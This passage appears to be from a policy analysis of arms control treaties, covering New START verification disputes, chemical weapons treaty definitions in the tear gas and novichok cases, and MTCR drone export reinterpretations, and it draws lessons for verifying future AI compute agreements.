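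Questions that these rules didn't answer went to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which had to meet at least twice a year unless both sides agreed otherwise. The definitions were in a protocol to the treaty, which the commission could change without new ratification, provided the changes did not alter substantive rights or obligations. For example, it modified the rules for exchanging data from missile test flights. But like the earlier commissions, it could act only if both sides agreed.

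Both governments used these procedures heavily for most of a decade. In the first year, each completed all 18 of its inspections and the two exchanged 1,800 notifications, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, counted 252 inspections and more than 14,700 notifications by early 2018. That is the maximum number of inspections for seven years, with each country allowed 18 a year.

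In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no known major detection failures under START, New START or the INF Treaty, which had the strongest verification systems that Washington and Moscow built. This finding cannot account for violations that were never detected, and it does not cover disputes over the treaties' scope.

### The exhibition of Avangard

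Avangard is a Russian hypersonic glider that carries a nuclear warhead. A ballistic missile lifts it, and it then manoeuvres through the atmosphere towards its target instead of following a predictable arc. Russia accepted that the treaty covered Avangard, though a government looking for an excuse could have argued that a weapon that glides for much of its journey isn't a ballistic missile. Russia was fitting the glider to the SS-19, an old intercontinental missile already on the treaty's list.

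Russia showed Avangard to American inspectors on 24–26 November 2019. Its Defence Ministry said the visit was meant to keep the treaty "viable and effective" (Dahlgren 2019, *Russia Shows Avangard Hypersonic Weapon to United States*). A month later Russia put the weapon on combat duty in the Orenburg region (Arms Control Association, *Russia Warns Time Running Out for New START*). By then the Americans had seen it, and its legal status was not in dispute.

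Russia had good reason to cooperate. The treaty was due to expire in February 2021, and Russia wanted to extend it, but the United States was undecided, partly because it worried about new Russian weapons. Russia also gave up very little by conceding that the treaty covered Avangard, since Avangard used a missile listed in the treaty.

The exhibition probably did not settle how inspectors could tell a covered Avangard from several ordinary warheads. Inspection rules let the hosts cover warheads, on the assumption that each was a fairly small cone with its own cover. A cover big enough for Avangard could hide several ordinary warheads. This would have mattered less under the 1991 treaty, which counted every SS-19 as six warheads regardless of its load. New START's more accurate counting rule depended on inspectors being able to identify what they were looking at, and its drafters had not anticipated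 a warhead of Avangard's shape.

### Converted bombers and launch tubes

New START, unlike its predecessor, allowed a party to convert a missile launcher so that it no longer counted toward the treaty's limits. A navy could disable some of a submarine's launch tubes and keep the submarine. A party could also remove bombers from the count by converting them to carry only conventional weapons.

On 5 February 2018, the day the ceilings took effect, Russia's Foreign Ministry objected that the United States had converted some Trident II submarine launchers and B-52H bombers in a way that left Russia unable to confirm that they could no longer be used for nuclear weapons. The United States had declared 800 launchers and bombers, the maximum, and Russia had declared 779. The United States would therefore have been over the limit if a single converted tube or bomber still counted.

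The United States maintained that its conversions complied with the treaty. Each side was entitled to an exhibition of the first converted item of each type, so the Russians did not have to rely on satellite photographs. The two sides disagreed about how thorough a conversion had to be. Engineers can reverse almost any modification with enough time and money, and the treaty did not specify how much of either a reversal had to require.

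The earlier conversion of the B-1B bomber had caused less trouble than that of the B-52H. The United States removed nuclear weapons from its entire B-1B fleet, and a special agreed statement provided for an exhibition and later checks. Nuclear and converted B-52Hs both remained in service, looked nearly alike and could share a base, which made a mistaken or dishonest count easier.

Russia maintained its complaint but stayed in the treaty, and in 2021 agreed to extend it for five years. The dispute therefore did little harm to the United States. As long as Russia valued the treaty, it could press its objection in the commission instead of dropping it or withdrawing.

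### Poseidon and Burevestnik

In March 2018, Vladimir Putin presented several unusual weapons, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Russia designed both to carry nuclear warheads over intercontinental distances, but neither is a ballistic missile or a heavy bomber.

New START distinguishes "new types" of weapon from "new kinds". A new type, such as a new intercontinental missile, meets an existing definition and counts automatically, while a new kind is a strategic weapon that fits none of the definitions. Under Article V, a party that believes the other is developing a new kind may raise it in the commission. According to the State Department's analysis, this provision added little because either party could already put any issue on the agenda.

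The Trump administration wanted the new Russian systems limited. Russia offered to discuss them, but said that including them would require an amendment and a new ratification. The treaty's text favored Russia. Even if the commission had agreed that Poseidon, an underwater drone, was a "new kind of strategic offensive arm", the three ceilings covered only missiles, bombers and their launchers and warheads, and the treaty had no rule for counting it. The American case was stronger when judged by the treaty's purpose, because limiting the weapons with which each country can destroy the other achieves less if one of them can add a new category.

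The gap was visible in 2010, and the United States had helped to keep it open. To protect their country's plans for fast conventional weapons, American negotiators said they would not treat future non-nuclear weapons of strategic range as "new kinds" if they fell outside the definitions. The two sides understood that a government deploying such a weapon would have to try to resolve any objection in the commission, but could deploy it in the meantime.

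Neither Poseidon nor Burevestnik was close to entering service in 2019, so neither side had to give way in the dispute. Russia's decision to develop them looks more like designing around a limit than scope-stretching. However, Moscow presented the weapons as a way to defeat American missile defences and would probably have wanted them under any treaty.

### After the inspections stopped

Both countries halted inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022 Russia refused to readmit American inspectors, and in November it postponed a meeting of the commission, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The United States declared Russia non-compliant in January 2023. The following month Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying that Russia could not admit Americans to its nuclear sites while Washington and its NATO allies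 sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine.

New START allowed withdrawal with three months' notice but had no clause on suspension, and the United States called Russia's suspension legally invalid. Russia promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits but stopped sending the data and notifications that helped the United States check compliance. The United States then withheld its own data and notifications and stopped facilitating Russian inspections. According to the U.S. State Department (2023), it continued to notify Russia of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

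The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) shows how the loss of inspections and data from Russia limited what the United States could verify. U.S. intelligence agencies still had high confidence that Russia had undertaken no large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024, but they could not tell whether it had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia had been close to that limit at its last declaration and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. Satellite images show silos and submarines, but not how many warheads each missile carries. The department acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty.

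Russia refused to attend commission meetings, so the commission did not meet to discuss the problem. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it would observe the ceilings but declined to provide information that might have eased American concerns. The procedures had worked by giving two willing governments facts and a place to argue, but they included no way to make an unwilling government share information or attend meetings.

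New START allowed only one extension, which ended on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the treaty's ceilings for another year, but the United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Trump called New START a "bad deal", and his under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense, Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported. The United States wanted China included. The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said that both sides saw a need for early talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November, they promised dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no new limits, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic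 Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*.

### Which procedures could work for AI

If two governments agreed to cap the computation used to train an AI model, and one later built a chip that their agreement didn't mention, a START-style exhibition would suit the case well. Inspectors could run agreed tests on a sample, and a commission could decide how many existing chips each new one should count as. Inspectors would still need a way to confirm that the chips in use matched the sample. START recorded the features by which inspectors could later recognise a missile for the same reason.

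A new training method is harder to exhibit than a new missile. New START required notice within five days of the first prototype missile's arrival at a declared site. A training method doesn't arrive at a site, so the parties would have to choose another event to trigger notice, such as the first training run above a certain size. A demonstration would also reveal more. Engineers can't learn how to build a missile by looking at its outside, but they may be able to copy a rival's training method once they learn how it works.

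An AI agreement could use a similar commission to update definitions, with almost no changes, but it would need to meet more than twice a year because developers release major models every few months. New START's experience with "new kinds" of weapons also suggests adding a pause. The agreement could treat a disputed chip or method as covered for, say, 90 days while the commission considers it. Without this pause, a state could finish a training run before the commission's first meeting on the dispute. The pause would need a firm end, because governments would worry about rivals raising objections merely to cause delay.

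AI negotiators would also have to choose between the two START counting methods. They could count the computation that each party actually uses, as New START counted actual warheads, or assume that every chip runs at full capacity, as the 1991 treaty assumed a full load on every missile. The second method would overstate how much computation most data centres use, and states would complain. But it requires much less access, since inspectors need to know only how many chips there are, not what they are doing. Verification would also suffer less if inspections stopped. After 2023, the Americans could still count Russian missiles but could no longer establish how heavily Russia had loaded them.

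Counting chips would be much harder than counting missiles. New START limited each side to hundreds of launchers and bombers, many of which were visible from orbit. A large data centre can hold more than 100,000 AI chips, each small enough to carry by hand. Manufacturers could give every chip a unique identifier, but someone would have to enter the data centre to read it. A trained model is even harder to track because it is a file, and anyone who has it can make identical copies.

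Baker is cautiously optimistic about rules on large-scale training. He argues that the main difficulties of checking AI hardware would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors managed, if governments first develop inspection methods that protect secrets at an acceptable cost. He also recommends starting with a limited verification system, since the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones. But precedent seems to have helped them more in starting inspections than in keeping them, since inspectors did not return after 2020 despite three decades of practice.

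## Chemical weapons: tear gas and novichok under two kinds of treaty text

Several disputes over the nuclear treaties began because a definition named particular hardware and a government later built something else. Negotiators can instead write a rule broad enough to cover weapons not yet invented. The two main treaties on chemical weapons allow a comparison. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 has about 350 words and condemns the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and of all analogous liquids, materials or devices". The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 runs to more than 200 pages and includes lists of chemicals defined by their molecular structure.

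In *Convergent Flexibility* (2026), Justin Canfil, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the Protocol's short text was better suited to new weapons. He distinguishes a rule's generality, the breadth of the category it names, from its vagueness, the uncertainty about where that category ends. He adapts an example from legal philosophy. A park's 1885 ban on "horse-drawn carriages" would not have covered the motor cars that appeared a year later, but a ban on "vehicles" would have. In his view, the Protocol worked like the ban on vehicles when the United States used tear gas in Vietnam, and the Convention worked like the ban on carriages when Russia used novichok, a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union.

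The history of tear gas partly supports him. His account of novichok has a more serious problem, because it leaves out the Convention's most important definition.

### "Super tear gas" in Vietnam

In March 1965 the press reported that American and South Vietnamese forces had used gas in combat. The main agent was CS, a much stronger irritant than older police tear gas. The forces also had DM, which causes nausea and so makes it hard to keep a gas mask on. Critics called these agents "super tear gas".

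The nickname exaggerated how new the chemicals were. Two American chemists first made CS in 1928, British government scientists developed it for riot control in the 1950s, and DM is older than the Protocol. The US Army's methods of using CS were newer. It packed CS into shells and bombs, and ground it into powders that could stay active for weeks. The chemicals' age weakens the case as a test of Canfil's theory, which is about technologies that a treaty's drafters could not have foreseen.

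American officials argued that the gases were more humane than bullets because they did not kill, and that police forces everywhere used them. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara walked through a cloud of tear gas to show that the effects wore off. The United States read "other gases" in the Protocol to mean gases similar to the asphyxiating and poisonous ones. The equally authoritative French text gave this reading some support, since it has *similaires* where the English has "other".

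The policing argument was weak because the Protocol applies only in war. The text also doesn't mention lethality. President Johnson's advisers privately doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between lethal and non-lethal agents, and Canfil puts the death rate from DM at 1 to 2 per cent or more. American troops used gas to drive people out of tunnels and bunkers into the open, where they could be shot, which made the gas harder to present as an alternative to killing.

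Foreign reaction was hostile, and even close allies complained. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly declared, by 80 votes to 3, that the rules embodied in the Protocol prohibited any chemical agent used in international conflicts for its toxic effects on people, animals or plants. Only Australia, which had troops in Vietnam, and Portugal, which was fighting colonial wars in Africa, joined the United States in voting against, though 36 countries abstained.

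Britain then moved towards the American position. In 1930 it had told other governments that the Protocol covered tear gas. In February 1970, after police had used CS in Northern Ireland, it announced that the Protocol did not cover CS because CS, unlike the tear gases of 1930, was not significantly harmful. Britain was stretching the treaty's scope on grounds of technical novelty, which a general text should discourage if Canfil is right.

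The American argument was also old by then. When Britain stated its view in 1930, the American delegate, Hugh Gibson, replied that governments would hesitate to give up in war a gas they used on their own citizens in peacetime. A dispute like the one in 1965 was predictable from that exchange.

### What Washington conceded

Canfil's best evidence comes from declassified American files. Richard Nixon wanted the United States to join the Protocol, which the Senate had never approved, so that it would have more influence in negotiations on a new chemical-weapons treaty. In August 1969 a government review found that "probably the balance of opinion favors" reading the Protocol as covering tear gas. Officials feared that if the United States joined while insisting that the Protocol did not cover tear gas, other countries would call it a lawbreaker. They could have attached a formal reservation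 exempting tear gas, but that would have implied that the text covered it.

The broad wording therefore made the American position hard to maintain, but Washington gave up less than Canfil's account suggests. Nixon sent the Protocol to the Senate in August 1970 with a statement that it did not cover riot-control agents or herbicides. The Foreign Relations Committee would not proceed on those terms, and the treaty stalled for four years. In December 1974 Gerald Ford's administration offered a compromise in which it would keep its legal interpretation but renounce the first use of riot-control agents in war as a matter of national policy. The Senate approved the Protocol that month.

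Ford put the policy into Executive Order 11850 in April 1975. The order still allows tear gas in "defensive military modes to save lives", such as rescuing downed aircrews, controlling rioting prisoners of war and responding to attackers who shelter behind civilians. The United States changed its conduct but never accepted that the Protocol required it to.

The timing also meant that the United States gave up little with this concession. American forces bought several thousand tonnes of CS during the war, but their last combat troops left Vietnam in 1973, two years before the order. As in the later dispute over the ABM Treaty, senators greatly influenced the outcome by withholding something the president wanted.

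One sentence of the 1993 Convention forbids parties to use riot-control agents, such as tear gas, "as a method of warfare". The drafters did not define that phrase, and the United States kept the exceptions in Ford's order. Jean Pascal Zanders, a chemical-weapons researcher, wrote in Arms Control Law's *Tear gas from the trenches into city streets* (2017) that the ban on riot-control agents in war undeniably dates from 1925, and in The Trench's *From irritant to tear-gas* that the battlefield roles the United States still assigns to them contravene the Convention. The argument has moved from whether tear gas is a prohibited gas to whether a particular use counts as warfare.

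### How novichok stayed off the lists

The Convention has two layers. The first is Article II, which, in the text published by the treaty's implementing body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), defines chemical weapons as "toxic chemicals and their precursors, except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The exception applies only if the types and quantities fit the permitted purpose. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on living things. A waterworks can therefore hold chlorine legally, but chlorine in a bomb is a chemical weapon. Specialists call this rule the general-purpose criterion.

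The second layer is an annex with three lists, called schedules. These determine which chemicals states must declare and which sites inspectors routinely visit. Schedule 1, the strictest, covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or as ingredients for them.

Soviet scientists began developing novichok agents in the 1970s under a secret programme called Foliant. According to Canfil, one stated aim was to find a legal way around the coming ban. Soviet negotiators did not propose the agents for the schedules. Western governments had learned of them by the 1990s. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that these governments also kept quiet, to protect their intelligence sources and avoid advertising a new class of nerve agent. As a result, Schedule 1 had a gap that both sides knew about.

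Outsiders could also have known, because Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, denounced it in a Moscow newspaper in 1992 and published chemical structures in a 2009 book. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered the subject in 2011 but found too little verifiable information.

On 4 March 2018, someone used a novichok nerve agent to poison the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Both survived. That June, in nearby Amesbury, Dawn Sturgess sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent, and she died in July.

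Britain took the case to the OPCW's Executive Council on 13 March. It said Russia was very probably implicated in the use of a chemical weapon, either deliberately or by losing control of its stock. It also accused Russia of failing for years to declare weapons programmes dating from the 1970s. Russia denied all the accusations. Laboratories working for the OPCW then confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Britain and its allies expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions.

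### The 2019 amendment

In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of novichok agents to Schedule 1. Russia made its own proposal in November. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) reports that the Western families covered at least 300 billion theoretically possible molecules, while Russia's versions of the same two families covered seven. Russia complained that the Western version would include chemicals of low toxicity.

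Russia also wanted to add chemicals that the US Army had once studied, and a group of 14 that some publications had described as novichoks. The OPCW's staff judged that the group of 14 did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, and the Executive Council rejected Russia's proposal. The Council had already recommended the Western proposal, but any party could object within 90 days, and Russia did. This sent both proposals to the annual conference of all the parties. Russia dropped the group of 14 in September 2019, and the conference adopted the rest of both proposals by consensus that November. The changes took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal.

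Russia had meanwhile announced it would demolish its old chemical-weapons research centre at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say novichok originated. Costanzi and Koblentz pointed out that if Russia finished the demolition before June 2020, it would not have to declare the site.

One of the four new entries, proposed by Russia, named a single molecule instead of a family. In April 2020, Costanzi and Koblentz urged the parties to add the rest of that molecule's family, along with a closely related family that neither proposal had included. That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a novichok-type agent that was on none of the schedules. The OPCW reported that the agent's structure combined features of two of the new entries, which fits the related family that Costanzi and Koblentz had named.

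### Did the specific text let Russia escape?

Canfil writes that the Chemical Weapons Convention "exhaustively enumerates all banned substances", and that its members could not find Russia in breach because novichok was not among them. He suggests that a general ban on "all weaponizable nerve agents" would have prevented this.

The Convention already had a broader ban than that. Under the general-purpose criterion in Article II, using novichok to poison someone has been illegal since the Convention took effect in 1997, so it was illegal in 2018. Costanzi and Koblentz say this explicitly. Canfil's article does not mention the criterion, and so does not explain why Britain could accuse Russia of a violation nine days after the attack, long before any amendment. He also wrongly writes that the Skripals died and that everyone agreed Russia was responsible.

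Russia denied having made or used novichok, and it never claimed that the agent was legal. If the British account is right, Russia concealed a violation and did not rely on a narrow reading of the schedules to defend it.

Canfil's distinction works better if applied separately to the Convention's two layers. Everyone understood that the general ban covered novichok. The schedules did not cover it, so the parties needed a formal amendment to bring it under inspection. Even within the schedules, the entries that described whole families held up better than the entry that named one molecule. This comparison is cleaner than his because both layers involve the same treaty, parties and weapon.

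Russia's denial is still only weak evidence that the treaty's wording mattered, because Russia would presumably have denied shooting Skripal too. Milton Leitenberg, a scholar of chemical and biological weapons, told CBRNe World (2026) that the main purpose of such poisonings is to kill the target, "just like a bullet". If so, the list probably had little influence on the choice of weapon.

The Navalny case also shows that a broad ban achieves little when a government refuses to cooperate. Russia first asked for an OPCW visit, but it never took place. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states formally asked Russia for clarification. Russia replied with a long set of documents that, according to Kelle, did not address their questions. The Convention lets a party demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another party's territory, but none did. Kelle doubts that such an inspection would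 have established who poisoned Navalny. He recommended that the parties reaffirm the general-purpose criterion at their review conference in May 2023, but the conference ended without an agreed final document.

### The law-enforcement exemption

The scope of a ban by purpose depends on which purposes it permits. The Convention permits medicine and other peaceful uses, protection against chemical weapons, certain military uses that do not rely on toxicity, and "law enforcement including domestic riot control". Law enforcement is the easiest of these to abuse, because it is the only one that permits using a chemical's toxicity against people without their consent.

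In October 2002 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. After three days Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic aerosol into the building, stormed it and killed the militants. About 130 hostages died, almost all from the aerosol. Russia's health minister said only that it was based on fentanyl, a powerful opioid. Ten years later British government scientists reported finding two such drugs in samples from survivors, one of them carfentanil, which vets use to sedate elephants.

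Russia faced few consequences under the Convention, since it could call the operation law enforcement and no party forced a decision at the OPCW. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use the gas but found that Russia had violated the hostages' right to life by planning the rescue badly.

Governments and lawyers spent years arguing about whether the exemption covers drugs that act on the central nervous system. Supporters of a wide exemption point to the word "including", which implies that law enforcement goes beyond riot control and may involve chemicals other than tear gas. Opponents answer that the types and quantities of chemicals must suit the purpose. Police cannot control the dose that each person in a crowded room inhales, and an amount that makes one person sleepy can stop another's breathing. In *Toxic Chemicals as Weapons for Law Enforcement*, the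 International Committee of the Red Cross distinguished these drugs from tear gas, which governments have long accepted as a police weapon.

The exemption can hide a military programme because preparations for police and military use look much the same. A government can study which anaesthetics work as aerosols, build devices to spread them and train special forces to use them, and say it is preparing to rescue hostages. The Convention requires states to name the chemicals they hold for riot control, but not the amounts, and it has no equivalent rule for other law-enforcement chemicals. Fentanyl and related drugs are also absent from the schedules. Outsiders would have to look for equipment that police don't need, such as mortar shells filled with anaesthetic, or for stocks far larger than any hostage rescue would require. Adding a chemical to Schedule 1 would rule out the law-enforcement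 justification, because states may use Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.

In December 2021 the parties decided that aerosolised use of these drugs is inconsistent with the law-enforcement exemption, which implies that stocks held for such use are chemical weapons. But only 85 of the treaty's 193 parties voted for the decision, while 10, including Russia, voted against it and 33 abstained. Because the parties did not all agree, Russia can still argue under the Vienna rules that the exemption is as wide as it was in 2002. The decision also applies only to aerosols and adds no duty to declare anything.

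An AI agreement could use the Convention's two layers, with a broad ban on certain uses and a separate list of hardware or systems that states must declare. The text should say that leaving something off the list does not make it legal. The exemptions, such as one for network defence, would need more careful drafting than the Convention's exemption for law enforcement. The agreement could require each party to declare every system it holds under an exemption, who is allowed to run it and how much computing power it can use.

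## The Missile Technology Control Regime: reclassifying drones in 2020 and 2025

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal arrangement in which 35 states coordinate their controls on missile exports. It is not legally binding, and it has no inspectors and no way to penalise a member. The United States and six other industrial democracies announced it in April 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons.

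The United States changed how it applies the regime's rules in 2020 and again in 2025 so that it could sell large drones more easily. It announced both changes and said each time that it still supported the regime.

### The rule and its escape clause

The MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* and their annex divide controlled items into two categories. Category I includes complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members accept a "strong presumption to deny" exports of these items "regardless of their purpose", and may approve them "only on rare occasions", after the buyer's government has given binding assurances. Category II contains less capable drones and many components, whose export governments are free to decide case by case. The Guidelines do not cover manned aircraft, and they leave every export decision to "the sole and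 sovereign judgement of the Government".

Both numbers date from 1983, when a Pentagon working group tried to define a nuclear-capable missile. The group took 500 kilograms from a weapons laboratory's estimate of the lightest warhead a new nuclear power was likely to build. It based 300 kilometres on the distances that mattered in Korea, the most compact region where it expected such missiles to spread. The limit is a proxy, like the performance thresholds in American chip export rules. It also covers aircraft that were not designed to carry nuclear weapons, such as the MQ-9 Reaper, which the American military uses for surveillance and air strikes.

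### From failed proposals to "national discretion"

Members can change the rules only by consensus. According to *Nonproliferation* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the United States made five related proposals after 2005 that would have moved some drones from Category I to Category II. The members last discussed them in 2008 and dropped them the next year. The United States then continued to follow the rule. In one case, officials helped an American manufacturer design around it by working out how to modify a drone so that it fell below the Category I line.

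The United States tried again in 2017. In March 2018 it proposed Category II treatment for drones with a maximum speed below 800 km/h, a limit meant to keep cruise missiles under the strict rule. Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary of state responsible for the policy, recounts the negotiations in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020). American officials took the proposal to five meetings of technical experts and two plenaries, and offered to lower the limit to 700 km/h and leave stealthy drones under the strict rule. Members still did not reach consensus at the October 2019 plenary in Auckland. Ford complained that a single "bellicose geopolitical revisionist" could block any reform, by which he probably meant Russia, a member since 1995.

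On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration announced that the United States would, on its own, treat drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II. The members that had held out against the compromise got a looser speed limit than the one they had been offered. In January 2021 the Commerce Department applied the policy to the drones it licenses, which are mostly civilian. Its rule, *Change to the License Review Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021), states that the United States "will invoke its national discretion" to treat the slower drones as Category II. Exports would still face a presumption of denial if the buyer seemed likely to use the drones to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

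President Biden kept the policy. In January 2025 he also gave officials more freedom to approve exports of Category I missiles, drones and space rockets to partners with strong export controls, according to Mondaq's *Biden Administration Updates Policy Guidance*. The change did not cover complete production facilities. That September the second Trump administration went further, announcing that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Stone and Catchpole, 2025) compared the new treatment to that of the F-16.

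### Is a presumption a ban?

Ford argued that the 2020 policy was consistent with both the letter and the spirit of the Guidelines. He wrote that evidence can overcome a presumption, as when a court convicts a defendant it had presumed innocent. In his view, members had come to treat the presumption of denial as a prohibition, although the only exports the Guidelines come close to prohibiting are those of production facilities. He said the United States was simply explaining, for the first time, when it considered the presumption overcome, and would still judge each sale on its merits.

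Ford is right that the Guidelines allow exceptions. But a court overcomes the presumption of innocence one defendant at a time, with evidence about that defendant. The American policy declared the presumption of denial overcome for a whole class of aircraft, based on their speed rather than on evidence about a particular sale. This is hard to reconcile with "only on rare occasions", which Ford applied to the faster systems. His argument that slow drones pose little nuclear danger also conflicts with the words "regardless of their purpose". The sovereignty clause supports his position better, but it could be used to justify almost any export.

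The earlier US requests for an amendment also weaken Ford's case. If the Guidelines already let a government treat slow drones as Category II, the United States had little need to spend more than two years seeking an amendment. Ford could answer that the United States wanted to change the rule for all members, and that its own policy only used the freedom each member already had.

The 2025 policy is a purer case of scope-stretching than the 2020 one, and harder to defend from the text. In 2020 the United States conceded that its drones were Category I items and claimed only that the presumption of denial no longer held for them. The 2025 policy reviews them like fighter aircraft, which comes close to applying the exemption for manned aircraft to drones, even though the annex lists unmanned aircraft by name. The State Department defended the change mostly on policy grounds, telling Congress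 that export controls must keep pace with technology and that its normal review of arms sales already takes proliferation into account.

Since the MTCR is not binding, the United States could have ignored it or left without breaking any law. It chose to reinterpret the text because it wanted the other members to keep refusing dangerous sales. Tom Karako, who directs the missile-defence project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said in CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025) that the regime lets the United States and its allies "wag our finger at each other" over exports. A government that has openly rejected a rule cannot easily criticise others for breaking it. Reinterpretation let the United States sell the drones and keep its standing to object when others sold missiles.

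### Obsolescence and precedent

Supporters of both changes argued that the rule no longer served its purpose. In 1987 the Soviet Scud was the only widely exported ballistic missile above the Category I line, and the main Western suppliers could hope to keep such weapons scarce by acting together. By 2020 many countries made drones. Ford argued that the presumption of denial gave the market to sellers who cared less about proliferation, including China. *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* (Dent and Rumley, 2025) points out that Chinese companies had already sold drones to American partners including Jordan, Saudi Arabia and Iraq. American export controls had therefore not kept drones out of those countries, and the Chinese drones came without the restrictions on use that the United States attaches to its own.

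The commercial version of this argument is weaker than it sounds. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, said in 2020 that buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones, which the Category I rule did not cover. Turkey's Bayraktar TB2, which Ukraine used in the first weeks of the Russian invasion, carries only about 150 kilograms. Turkey also belongs to the MTCR, so American companies could have competed with the TB2 under the same rules.

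Stohl's main objection was that the decision allowed others to ignore international restraints, according to *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) reports an earlier warning from Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official. He said in February 2018 that relaxing the rule for drones could legitimise a later decision by the regime to relax it for ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads, since armies increasingly use those in ordinary wars too.

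The regime has made no such decision, but American policy has moved in that direction. Biden's memorandum of January 2025 covered missiles. Days after the September announcement, Karako called the change "wholly insufficient" in CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* and proposed a presumption of approval for close allies that want long-range missiles. He argued, much as Van Diepen had expected, that missiles had become ordinary weapons. The drone decisions may not have caused any of this, because the war in Ukraine and worry about China had raised demand for missiles anyway.

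### Sales and imitation

Before 2020 the United States had sold large drones only to a few close allies, including France and Britain. In November 2020 the State Department proposed sales of the MQ-9B, a newer version of the Reaper, to Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. In March 2025 it approved the sale of eight to Qatar. By July 2026 the manufacturer, GA-ASI (2026), listed Britain, Belgium and Japan's coast guard as foreign operators of the MQ-9B, and reported orders from Canada, Denmark, Poland, Germany, India, Qatar and Taiwan. Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI* put the deals signed so far at $12 billion.

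It is unclear how many of these sales resulted from the reinterpretations. Britain and Belgium had chosen the aircraft before July 2020, and India and Qatar had their approvals before September 2025. Neither the Emirates nor Saudi Arabia is on the list. Saudi Arabia's request for more than 100 MQ-9s was the sale most often linked to the 2025 change, but the list covers only one model, and ten months is a short time for an arms deal of that size. The effect of the 2020 policy disappointed some of its supporters. Karako wrote that the State Department's nonproliferation offices, which drafted the detailed guidance, added delays and conditions.

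No other member seems to have published a similar reinterpretation. But a member that wants to export a Category I drone does not need to publish one, because the Guidelines leave the decision to its own judgement. In 2023 Turkey's largest drone maker agreed to sell Saudi Arabia the Akinci, which can carry well over 500 kilograms. Turkey may have taken the American decision as permission, or it might have sold the drones for the money regardless. Ford complained that members say little about when they consider the presumption overcome, so outsiders cannot reliably count the exceptions before and after 2020.

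### How much warning there was

The 2020 decision surprised few people who followed arms exports. Manufacturers had lobbied for looser rules for nearly a decade, arguing that they would otherwise lose customers to foreign competitors, and they stepped up the campaign in 2017.

| Public or diplomatic sign | Date | Time before the July 2020 decision |
|---|---|---|
| The United States proposes the 800 km/h line to other members | March 2018 | 28 months |
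| Ford says publicly that American patience has limits | February 2019 | 17 months |
| The Auckland plenary ends without consensus | October 2019 | 9 months |
| Reuters reports the planned reinterpretation | 12 June 2020 | 6 weeks |

Outsiders could learn about the proposal from public sources. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2019), published in February 2019, described the argument about foreign competition and the proposed speed limit, but did not give the figure. *U.S. Aims to Expand Drone Sales* (Kimball, 2020) reports that by the time Reuters published its story, the export agencies had agreed to the change and the administration had told the two largest manufacturers.

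The failed amendment was especially informative because it showed what the United States wanted, including the approximate number. Press reports were more reliable but came too late for other members to do much. The press gave even less notice in 2025, when *Trump to reinterpret 1987 missile treaty to sell heavy attack drones abroad* (Stone, 2025) reported the plan ten days before the announcement. By then, however, observers also had the 2020 precedent, the Saudi request from that spring and an April executive order meant to speed up arms exports.

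The history of the MTCR doesn't show how often lobbying, foreign competition and a blocked amendment are followed by a reinterpretation. It would look the same if these warning signs had appeared in twenty export arrangements and a government had reinterpreted only this one. The MTCR itself had one false alarm, when the American proposals after 2005 failed in much the same way as the later ones but no reinterpretation followed for more than a decade. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to select cases by their warning signs, without knowing how they ended, and include those in which the government gave up or withdrew. Experiments that vary the wording of a treaty avoid some of this problem.

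### Nothing to detect

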